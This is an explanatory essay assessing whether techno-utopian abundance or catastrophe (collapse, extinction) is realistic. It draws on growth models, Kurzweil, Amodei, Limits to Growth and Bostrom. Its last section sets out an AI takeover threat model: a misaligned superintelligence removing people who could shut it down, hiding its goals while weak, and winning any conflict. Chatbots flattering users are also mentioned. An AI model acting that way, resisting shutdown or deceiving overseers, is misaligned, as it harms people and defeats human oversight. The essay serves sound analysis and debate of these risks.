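# Whether utopian or catastrophic technological futures are realistic

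## What makes a future extreme, and what "realistic" means

Some people expect machines, medicine and cheap energy to bring material abundance and end most disease. Others expect the same inventions, or the growth they feed, to end in the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Gradualists expect large changes, but over many decades, because natural laws, construction times and the habits of firms and households slow them down. An extreme future is one far outside the historical range, which includes abundance, collapse and extinction but not the gradualist forecast. The dispute covers farming, energy, materials and population as well as artificial intelligence (AI), which supplies much of the recent evidence. People in the dispute often use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

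### Techno-optimism

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. "Prevails" sets a fairly high standard. Suppose the world is mostly bad and the only change is that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week. The world improves, but on Danaher's account nobody has grounds for optimism, because the bad still outweighs the good. Peter Königs, in a published reply, rejects this account and requires only that an optimist believe technology makes the world better. The disagreement matters much less for extreme futures than for mild hopes, since radical abundance would meet either standard.

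Danaher's more useful contribution is an argument template with four premises that any techno-optimist has to defend:

- The facts premise: a statement of how things are, or probably will be. Example: by some date, most of the diseases that now kill people will have cures.
- The values premise: the standards for judging those facts, such as the worth of a long and healthy life.
- The evaluation premise: judged by those standards, the good probably prevails.
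- The technology premise: technology probably plays a key role in making that so.

The template helps identify which premise a critic is disputing. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues from past facts. He lists many kinds of improvement over the last 250 to 300 years, including life expectancy, child mortality and poverty, so a critic who rejects one standard still has to answer the rest. Transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond present human limits, argue from future facts. A reader who thinks very long lives would be tedious is disputing their values premise, but whether their future is realistic depends mostly on the facts premise, which a reader disputes by arguing that the cures will not arrive.

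Danaher finds the optimist's case weakest on long-range prediction. He concedes that we can plausibly predict technology only a few years ahead and that anything further is dubious. Past progress came in bursts, some of them due to luck, so there is little basis for extrapolating a smooth trend. He adds that the same ignorance counts against confident pessimism.

Techno-optimism also varies in strength. The strong form holds that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The moderate form holds that the good will probably prevail by a moderate margin, with technology playing an important part. The weak form holds only that the good could prevail by a small margin, with technology important but not decisive. People can mix these commitments, for example by holding that a vast improvement is merely possible.

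Danaher thinks strong techno-optimism is indefensible but defends a modest form based on human agency. He argues that technology could help the good prevail, that whether it does depends partly on collective effort, and that people are more likely to make that effort if they believe this outcome is possible. He concludes that they should cultivate the belief and act on it. The claim that belief makes effort more likely is shaky. Danaher's evidence for it comes from psychology, including studies of romantic couples and of patients with HIV or breast cancer, and a finding about how patients cope does not easily apply to whole societies. In any case, the modest form is closer to a policy than a forecast, since someone could adopt it and still think utopia very unlikely.

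### Two kinds of techno-pessimism

Danaher treats techno-pessimism as the mirror image of techno-optimism, the view that the bad will prevail over the good. This includes catastrophism, the view that technology or the growth it drives is likely to end in collapse or extinction. Economists also use "techno-pessimism" to mean that future inventions will raise living standards less than past ones did. The economist Robert Gordon is the best-known defender of this second view, and "the stagnation view" is a clearer name for it.

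The two make opposite predictions about the power of technology. Someone who fears that an engineered pathogen will kill billions has to believe that biotechnology will become extremely powerful. Someone who holds the stagnation view expects the next fifty years of biotechnology to be rather disappointing. A run of startling breakthroughs would support the catastrophist's premise and embarrass the stagnationist. (Catastrophists who worry about exhausted resources hold a mixed position: they need technology strong enough to keep consumption growing and too weak to find substitutes.)

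The stagnation view also doesn't commit anyone to pessimism as Danaher defines it. A person can hold that view and think that life in rich countries is already good and will improve slowly, and that nothing terrible is coming.

### Where the extreme begins

Researchers have a fairly settled threshold for extreme economic growth, based on gross world product. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now Coefficient Giving), defines this as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) notes that gross world product has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. He reserves the term "explosive growth" for 30% a year, at which the world economy would double every two to three years.

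*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires gross world product in a given year to exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years. This excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If a war halved world output and reconstruction then raised it by 40% in a year, growth would exceed 30%, but output would still be only 70% of its earlier peak.

Other thresholds are lower. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, the full text behind Davidson's summary, mentions a definition of "transformative AI" by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that requires growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year. Forecasters have also used a threshold of output reaching 115% of its previous peak. The economy doubles in five years at 15% annual growth and in a little over two and a half at 30%, so two people who both expect "transformative" growth may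 expect rather different worlds. All these thresholds measure only output. An economy could pass every one while most people stayed poor or sick, and reaching utopia would also require Danaher's values and evaluation premises.

Catastrophe can also be defined numerically. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly on short-range questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe would mean more than 800 million deaths.

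Neither number covers everything people fear. A collapse of governments and trade that killed 9% of humanity would not count as a catastrophe, nor would one that killed 15% evenly over twenty years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the broader idea of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive.

Other sources use very different thresholds. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed defining a global catastrophe as any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars. That number of deaths is one eightieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2023 summary of forecasts from another series of questions, defines "near extinction" as the loss of at least 95% of the population within 25 years.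 That could leave 400 million people alive, about 80,000 times as many as the tournament's definition of extinction permits. Any table that lists probabilities for such different events together should come with a warning that the definitions differ.

### Three questions inside "realistic"

A person who calls a future realistic may mean that physics allows it, that it is probable, or that it could come by a certain date.

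A physicist might call the end of most disease realistic because no law of nature forbids the repair of a damaged cell. A doctor who runs drug trials might call it a fantasy because each treatment needs years of testing, and nobody will have tested enough of them by 2045. These views don't contradict each other, because the physicist is talking about what natural law allows and the doctor about what can happen by a certain date. Neither has given a probability, and an actuary who put the chance at 10% by 2100 could agree with both.

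Whether physical law permits a given future is a yes-or-no question, but the answer may have no bearing on any date that people care about. Danaher discusses the objection that no good state of affairs can last forever, because the energy available for useful work keeps falling. He points out that someone who accepts this can still be optimistic about the time that remains. Conversely, a design that breaks no physical law may not be built for centuries, or ever. The word "possible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that natural law permits something, or only that nobody can rule it out, which is the meaning Danaher's weak optimism requires.

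A forecast needs both a probability and a date, because the probability depends on the date. The tournament asked about the same outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, which is 3,800 times higher. Someone who calls AI extinction "unrealistic" without giving a date leaves out the most important detail. *Explosive growth from AI automation* is more specific. It puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century, which gives readers a threshold, a probability and a deadline to disagree with.

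Precise questions remove confusion but do not produce agreement. Everyone in the tournament worked from the same definitions and dates, and had a financial incentive to persuade others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially moved the other side.

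### Growth rates and the shapes of curves

Much of the argument about dates depends on compounding, in which each gain multiplies the result of earlier gains. A quantity doubles in about 70 years if it grows by 1% a year, 28 years at 2.5%, and 20 years at 3.5%. The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate written as a fraction. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation.

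Small differences in annual growth rates produce large differences in outcomes over a century. Growth of 1% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7 in a hundred years, 2.5% by about 12, and 3.5% by about 31. Growth of 30% a year would multiply it by roughly 250 billion, which is a good reason to think such explosive growth must eventually end.

Growth at a constant percentage rate follows an exponential curve, one of four shapes that recur in forecasts. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. An S-curve starts out almost exponential and levels off as it nears a limit. In its simplest version, the yearly increase is r × y × (1 − y/K), where y is the present size, K is the limit and r is the growth rate when y is far below K. While y is small, the term in brackets is close to one and the limit has hardly any effect. The increase falls to zero as y approaches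 K.

Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, as it can when better machines help design still better ones. If the rate rises in proportion to size, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before then.

The table shows four quantities that start at 100 and initially grow at 3% a year, with growth calculated continuously. The S-curve has a limit of 400.

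| Years from start | Linear | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 116 | 116 | 118 |
| 10 | 130 | 133 | 135 | 143 |
| 30 | 190 | 210 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 400 | 379 | 2,009 | none (infinite after about 33 years) |

After five years the four curves are within three points of each other, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide, so an observer could not tell from the early data which curve they were on. After thirty years the curve in the last column is growing at 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, though it began at the same 3% as the others. The curves diverge because their mechanisms differ in whether a limit exists, how far off it is, and whether growth feeds back on its own rate.

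Economic history shows the difficulty on a large scale. In the most advanced economies, output per head has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which looks exponential. Over the last 10,000 years, the growth of gross world product has accelerated, which looks faster than exponential. The abstract of Davidson's report, reproduced in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, offers one explanation for both patterns. For most of history, higher output increased labour, capital and technology, which raised output further. Then birth rates fell as societies grew richer, a change called the demographic transition, and higher output no longer led to more labour.

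Forecasts of economic growth can depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a growth model to the long historical series. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% probability that world growth will reach 30% a year or more by 2043, while standard extrapolations give about 3% or less. Roodman's result depends on a feedback mechanism that has been weak for over a century, and the standard figure assumes it will stay weak. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which gives even odds of explosive growth, warns that such forecasts extend models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

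## The case for a radically better future

Anyone who expects radical abundance has to explain why growth in the richest countries, steady for so long, would speed up. Three well-known explanations come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, and from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They disagree about speed and about limits, but they build on much the same argument:

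- The problem premise: most hardship comes from problems that knowledge can solve.
- The accumulation premise: knowledge accumulates, so each generation starts from what earlier ones learned.
- The tools premise: people can improve the means of producing knowledge, including instruments, computers and perhaps researchers themselves.
- The conclusion: progress can go far faster than it has in the past.

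All of these belong to Danaher's facts premise.

### Hardship as a problem of knowledge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. As evidence, he lists past successes, such as that people invented the Green Revolution when they were starving and electric light when they were in the dark. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", until every physical good is as cheap as a pencil. He denies being a utopian and says that change happens only on the margin, but the journalist David Meyer (2023) calls the manifesto utopian in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

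Crawford argues the same premise with more care in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. Its later chapters came out during 2025, and according to his newsletter archive, *The Roots of Progress*, MIT Press will publish a revised version. In a chapter on the Roots of Progress site, he imagines mastery over biology, information, space, energy, matter and the environment, including cures for all disease and for ageing. He points out that people in 1800 thought they had enough, though nearly all of them were extremely poor by present standards. He also defends "mere" conveniences because their effects add up. Refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners together transformed domestic life.

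Crawford treats shortages of materials as shortages of energy, because with enough energy people could extract metals from seawater or common clay. He estimates that the remaining fossil fuels would last only 68 years if the world used ten times as much energy as now, so the future he describes depends on solar, nuclear and geothermal power. He accepts that growth would eventually exhaust something on Earth, perhaps the planet's capacity to shed heat, but thinks such limits are "orders of magnitude away". He prefers "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a world that keeps getting a little better, and rejects any final, perfect state.

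The main objection to the problem premise is that much hardship persists although people already know how to end it. Andreessen himself cites President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which the country did not build even though engineers knew how. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked technically. He replies that better knowledge can reduce how much cooperation a solution needs. For example, malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, whereas health workers would have to give a single-dose vaccine only once.

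That reply works well for disease but much less well for war or bad government. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of advanced AI would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth in those countries, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace.

### Whether ideas run out

Knowledge accumulates partly because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. A thousand workers need a thousand drills but only one drill design. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Crawford draws on this point and on the economist Paul Romer to conclude that a larger population makes everyone richer, because more people have more ideas and everyone can share them.

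Gordon, defending the stagnation view, objects that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. Crawford answers that this is true of every invention. A harder objection to answer is that progress takes more and more research. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, a rise of about 7% a year. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and newcomers have to study longer before they can add anything.

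Crawford accepts the finding but denies that it predicts stagnation. He says ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet growth accelerated because there were ever more researchers with better tools. For growth to continue, research effort must keep growing too, which he concedes is a problem. In the growth model of Charles Jones, one of the four economists, growth fades towards zero if population levels off. A larger share of people could go into research, but that share can't exceed 100%.

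Crawford's solution is to automate research. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he suggests that AI could begin a fourth age of production. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the Stone Age, a fraction of a percent in the age of farming, and single-digit percentages in the industrial age. If this pattern continued, the next age would bring sustained double-digit growth. Three ages are very few to extrapolate from, though, and the argument depends far more on what AI could do as a researcher than on the pattern.

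### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) relies most heavily on the tools premise. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage produces more capable methods that help produce the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Engineers then switch to another method, and the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth.

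His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive methods, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil concludes from this, and from a much looser history of inventions, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A rate that doubled exactly every ten years would give about 14,800 years, but he expects the doubling time to shrink as well. He calls the outcome the Singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is not Amodei's essay of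 the same name, reports that he has given 2029 as the date for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 as the date for people multiplying their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, Michael Bess objects that nobody can sustain exponential growth. If progress doubled in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, it would be infinite after 28 years, which is absurd. Kurzweil replies that the growth rates stay finite, however large they look. He grants that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until the food runs out, but says that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity. He thinks matter and energy do limit intelligence, but that nobody will approach that limit this century.

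In Kurzweil's mathematical model, the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to the resources devoted to computing. But in chip research, an eighteenfold increase in effort only kept chips improving at the steady rate of Moore's law. Kurzweil also has no measure of general progress comparable to his data on computers, and the price of a calculation can fall a billionfold without a similar fall in the price of a house or a hip operation.

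### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Amodei is more cautious than Kurzweil about limits and describes the results in more detail. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks and direct laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

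To estimate how much such a system could achieve, he borrows the economist's idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Likewise, a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from cleverer biologists. Amodei proposes asking of each task how much being smarter helps, and over what period. He lists five factors that would hold back even a very capable system:

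- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
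- Constraints from humans: laws, clinical-trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments all slow things down, and an AI that respects people would not override them.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

The last of these is a physical ceiling, a limit set by the laws of nature that no technology can overcome. Chaos comes close to being one. The rest are mostly rate limits, which restrict how fast something can change, and Amodei expects them to loosen over time. For instance, a capable AI might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system.

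Biology runs into most of these limits, but Amodei still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds such discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came late. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei guesses that this would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

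He doubts a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. More laboratories can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, an apparent obstacle to rapid medical progress, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approve very effective treatments faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, for example. If AI produced drugs with large effects, each could take about a year, leaving time for a few attempts at each within the decade. Amodei expects the results to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural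 infectious disease, a reduction of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Some of these forecasts go further than the trends Amodei cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and he concedes that slowing ageing will require different methods. The tenfold figure has even weaker support. He lists discoveries that succeeded and looked obvious afterwards, but he doesn't count the promising ideas that led nowhere, so his list can't show how often a cleverer biologist would have chosen the ideas that worked.

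Some readers think Amodei gives too little weight to the factors that slow progress, and others too much. Crawford accepts these factors and concludes that AI will probably take decades to transform most of the economy. He notes that inventors built steam engines in the early 1700s, but farmers still ploughed mainly with horses in the early 1900s. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, whose boldest claims are about research and whose timeline starts only once AI is very powerful. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for five to ten years when it could go far beyond them. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that each gain in intelligence will matter less while other factors hold progress back.

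Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI but discusses its dangers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei's first essay described only what might happen "if everything goes right".

### How far each premise reaches

A gradualist can accept the problem and accumulation premises, which support the moderate conclusion that life will keep improving for as long as research effort keeps growing. If income per head grows 2% a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century, which is already enough to support Crawford's claim that people today will look poor to their descendants.

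The extreme conclusion depends on a strong version of the premise about tools. Better instruments have helped researchers for centuries, and as Crawford points out, past growth already includes their contribution. To break with the trend, machines would have to replace human researchers, so that the supply of researchers no longer depended on births. Shortages of other inputs must also not hold the machines back for long. Energy could be such a shortage, judging by Crawford's own figures. He expects the United States to have enough computing power for 100 AI assistants per person by roughly 2037. In the Roots of Progress chapter, he calculates that on Nvidia's H100 chips they would draw about 12 terawatts, more than half of the world's current energy use. More efficient chips would reduce that, but the assistants would still need new power plants.

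The three optimists' forecasts depend on different amounts of acceleration. Kurzweil's require technology as a whole to accelerate, with a new method always ready when an old one reaches its limits. Crawford attaches no date to most of his hopes and, in Big Think's *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*, says that progress happens only when people choose it, which rules out a law like Kurzweil's. Amodei's medical forecasts require rapid acceleration in biology for about a decade, but they could come true even if housing and government hardly changed. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, well below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

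## The case for catastrophe

Catastrophists make several different arguments. Some expect growth to deplete the resources and ecosystems that support it. Others fear a weapon so cheap that almost anyone could make it, or machines that escape human control because they are more capable than people. A more recent argument is that people could slowly lose their influence even if no machine rebels. These arguments make different assumptions about speed, the power of technology and how people respond, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

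### Growth that overshoots its limits

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, used a computer model called World3 built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model connects population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive its growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital yields more output to invest in further capital. The supply of farmland and minerals and nature's capacity to absorb pollution limit this growth.

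Growth could follow an S-curve and level off as it nears the limits. In World3 it ends in collapse because people respond to the limits late. A pollutant may take years to pass through soil, water and food before it harms anyone. If pollution grows by 3.5% a year and does its harm 20 years after release, the yearly amount will have doubled by the time anyone notices the harm from this year's pollution. The 1972 book simulated a gradual phase-out of the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

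In the team's "standard run", which continues past patterns, the collapse happens in these steps:

- Industry grows and uses up the most accessible resources.
- Extracting the rest takes a rising share of capital.
- Too little capital remains to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output falls.
- Food production falls too, because farms depend on industry for fertiliser and energy.
- Population keeps rising for a while, then shrinks as hunger and poor medical care raise the death rate.

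To test the objection that technology would remove the limits, the team added one improvement after another. Growth still ended before 2100 in every run.

| Assumptions | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| Past patterns continue | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also, recycling cuts the new material needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
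| Also, crop yields double | Pollution |
| Also, every family has only the children it wants | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

These improvements happen once, while growth continues. A fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output offsets only two doublings of output, or about 40 years of growth at 3.5%. If technology improved every year as fast as output grew, pollution would not rise. A later version of World3 comes closer to testing this with its "comprehensive technology" scenario, which assumes technical progress of 4% a year (Herrington, 2021, *Update to Limits to Growth*). In that scenario, the rising cost of technology eventually causes a decline, but no collapse.

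Economists also objected that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to find more of it or use something else. Herrington answers one version of this objection, Robert Solow's prediction that the public would demand higher taxes on scarce resources, by pointing out that governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. This is a good answer to the prediction about taxes, but scarcity can raise prices without them.

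Herrington also compared the later model with data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution. The comprehensive technology scenario was among the closest fits for seven variables, the standard run with doubled resources for six, the standard run itself for four, and a "stabilized world", in which people deliberately limit family size and industrial output, for three. The two best-fitting scenarios both show growth stopping within a decade or so, but collapse follows only in the one with doubled resources. Her findings are inconclusive on collapse, as she says, because those two scenarios barely diverge before 2020. A good fit up to that date supports the model's account of growth, which few people dispute, much more than its account of what comes afterwards.

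In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the *Limits to Growth* model to fit the data. They let 35 of its parameters vary and searched for the values that best matched eight data series. This reduced their overall measure of error by 18% compared with the standard run. In the adjusted model, collapse occurs between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out.

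The better fit has some odd features. The adjusted share of people in the labour force is 1.02, which means more workers than people available to work. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116, and the fit for food and human welfare is worse than in the standard run. The resource data are also weak, because Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption to represent all non-renewable resources. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, had noted that the model's assumptions about resources and pollution are hard to check against data. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peaks, and say that the model's equations hold only while growth continues, because a collapse would change how people behave. The model therefore offers a reason to expect growth to stop, but very little evidence about how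 bad the decline would be.

This route to catastrophe requires only ordinary growth of a few percent a year. It assumes that technology can't keep finding substitutes or cleaning up waste indefinitely, and that people wait for visible harm before they act. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) did not claim that this delay was inevitable. It presented its model runs as scenarios, including one in which the world stabilizes and avoids collapse, whereas the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast famines within a few years.

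### Destructive power that becomes cheap

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that greatly help people, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. No one has drawn a black ball so far, but people keep drawing and have no reliable way to put a ball back. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an essay version of the argument, points out that even if people forgot a dangerous discovery, later physicists would make it again.

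Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real ones need rare materials and large facilities that usually only states can afford, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If glass, metal and an electric current had been enough to make one, governments could not have controlled the ingredients, and sooner or later someone would have used such a weapon.

The danger depends heavily on how many people could build the weapon. Suppose a million people could, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. If only a thousand people could build it, the chance would be 0.1%. If the weapon becomes cheaper to build, more people can build it, so an attack can go from unlikely to likely even if no one becomes more violent.

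Cheap weapons are only one of the vulnerabilities that Bostrom describes:

- Easy mass destruction: individuals or small groups can kill millions with ordinary materials.
- A safe first strike: a state can gain a decisive advantage by attacking before its rivals do.
- Accumulated harm: many people profit from an activity that does a little damage each time and ruins everyone in total, like a much worse form of global warming.
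- Hidden danger: an invention or experiment turns out to be disastrous by accident. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point reach capabilities that almost certainly devastate it, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and at least a few people would choose to cause destruction. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of at least 15% of humanity or a loss of more than half of world output that lasts over a decade.

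His remedy is much stronger policing and global government. A passage that readers discuss in the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says that synthetic biology might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. It adds that a general defence against such inventions would need constant worldwide surveillance, in some cases before the invention exists. The essay assumes that some black balls of this kind exist. But a government powerful enough to prevent every such attack could do terrible harm itself, and its citizens would have very little power to remove it.

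The urn also leaves out the order of inventions. A cheap engineered virus would be far less dangerous in a world that already had cheap, rapid vaccines, so whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on what people invented before it. The hypothesis also gives no date by which a black ball should appear, so a century without one would not refute it.

Most versions of this route require technology to become very powerful, but not fast overall growth. The version involving cheap weapons also requires destructive power to spread before defences do. This route depends on governments staying too weak or too divided to intervene in time.

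### Loss of control to more capable machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, an article about the book, reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of human extinction from such a machine at 99.5%, and that Soares puts them above 95%. Yudkowsky thinks people could one day learn to align superintelligence with human values, and would then need it to settle other solar systems, so he does not oppose it in principle.

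The argument assumes that someone can build such a machine. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book claims that OpenAI and other large companies are already trying. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" reply that it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that society will adapt to it as it did to them. If they are right, the book's warning may never apply, but their reply is mostly about whether the machine will exist, not what it would do.

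The next premise is that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow these systems more than they build them. Training adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands in detail how those numbers produce its behaviour. Some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, though no company trained them to, and kept flattering users after companies tried to stop it. The best reply is that such failures are usually close to what training rewarded. Users like agreement, so a system trained to please them learns to flatter. That suggests flawed goals, but not necessarily goals unrelated to people.

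Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that almost any such goal would be fatal. Even without hating anyone, a superintelligence could pursue its goal further by taking the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and it would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. The argument is much less convincing if the machine cares about people even slightly, since keeping them alive would take only a tiny share of its resources. How much it would care depends on the previous premise, so the two premises are not independent.

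They also claim that the machine would win any conflict, relying partly on a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which takes up one of the book's three parts. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that they build their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If "superintelligent" means able to defeat all opposition, the machine wins by definition, and the question is whether anyone could build it. If it only means extremely good at reasoning, the machine would still need laboratories, factories and time for experiments, which might slow an attack just as they slow the development of a cure.

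Finally, the argument assumes that people get no second chance. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares think safety research is nowhere near ready. The most serious reply is that developers can practise on weaker systems, whose failures are survivable. This helps only if the lessons carry over to stronger systems. A system that is too weak to escape has less reason to hide its goals than one that could succeed, so the weaker system's good behaviour may be poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave. But if each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers should get many opportunities to notice that their methods are failing.

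Critics have also attacked the book's standard of proof. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds examples that don't quite make sense and premises the book doesn't fully explain. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book offers no theory that data could refute. Mechanize is an AI company with an interest in the outcome, but its complaint is reasonable. Although nobody can demand a record of past extinctions, one can ask what the theory predicts about the systems that come before a superintelligence, and those predictions could prove wrong.

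The high probabilities of extinction are hard to defend. Even if someone builds the machine, the argument depends on four more premises: the goals go wrong, the wrong goals are fatal, the machine wins, and no correction comes in time. If each has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is 66%. For that chance to reach 95%, the four probabilities must average almost 99%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the case as open, and nobody can justify near-certainty while the premises are unsettled. But moderate doubts about each premise can still leave a probability high enough to alarm most people.

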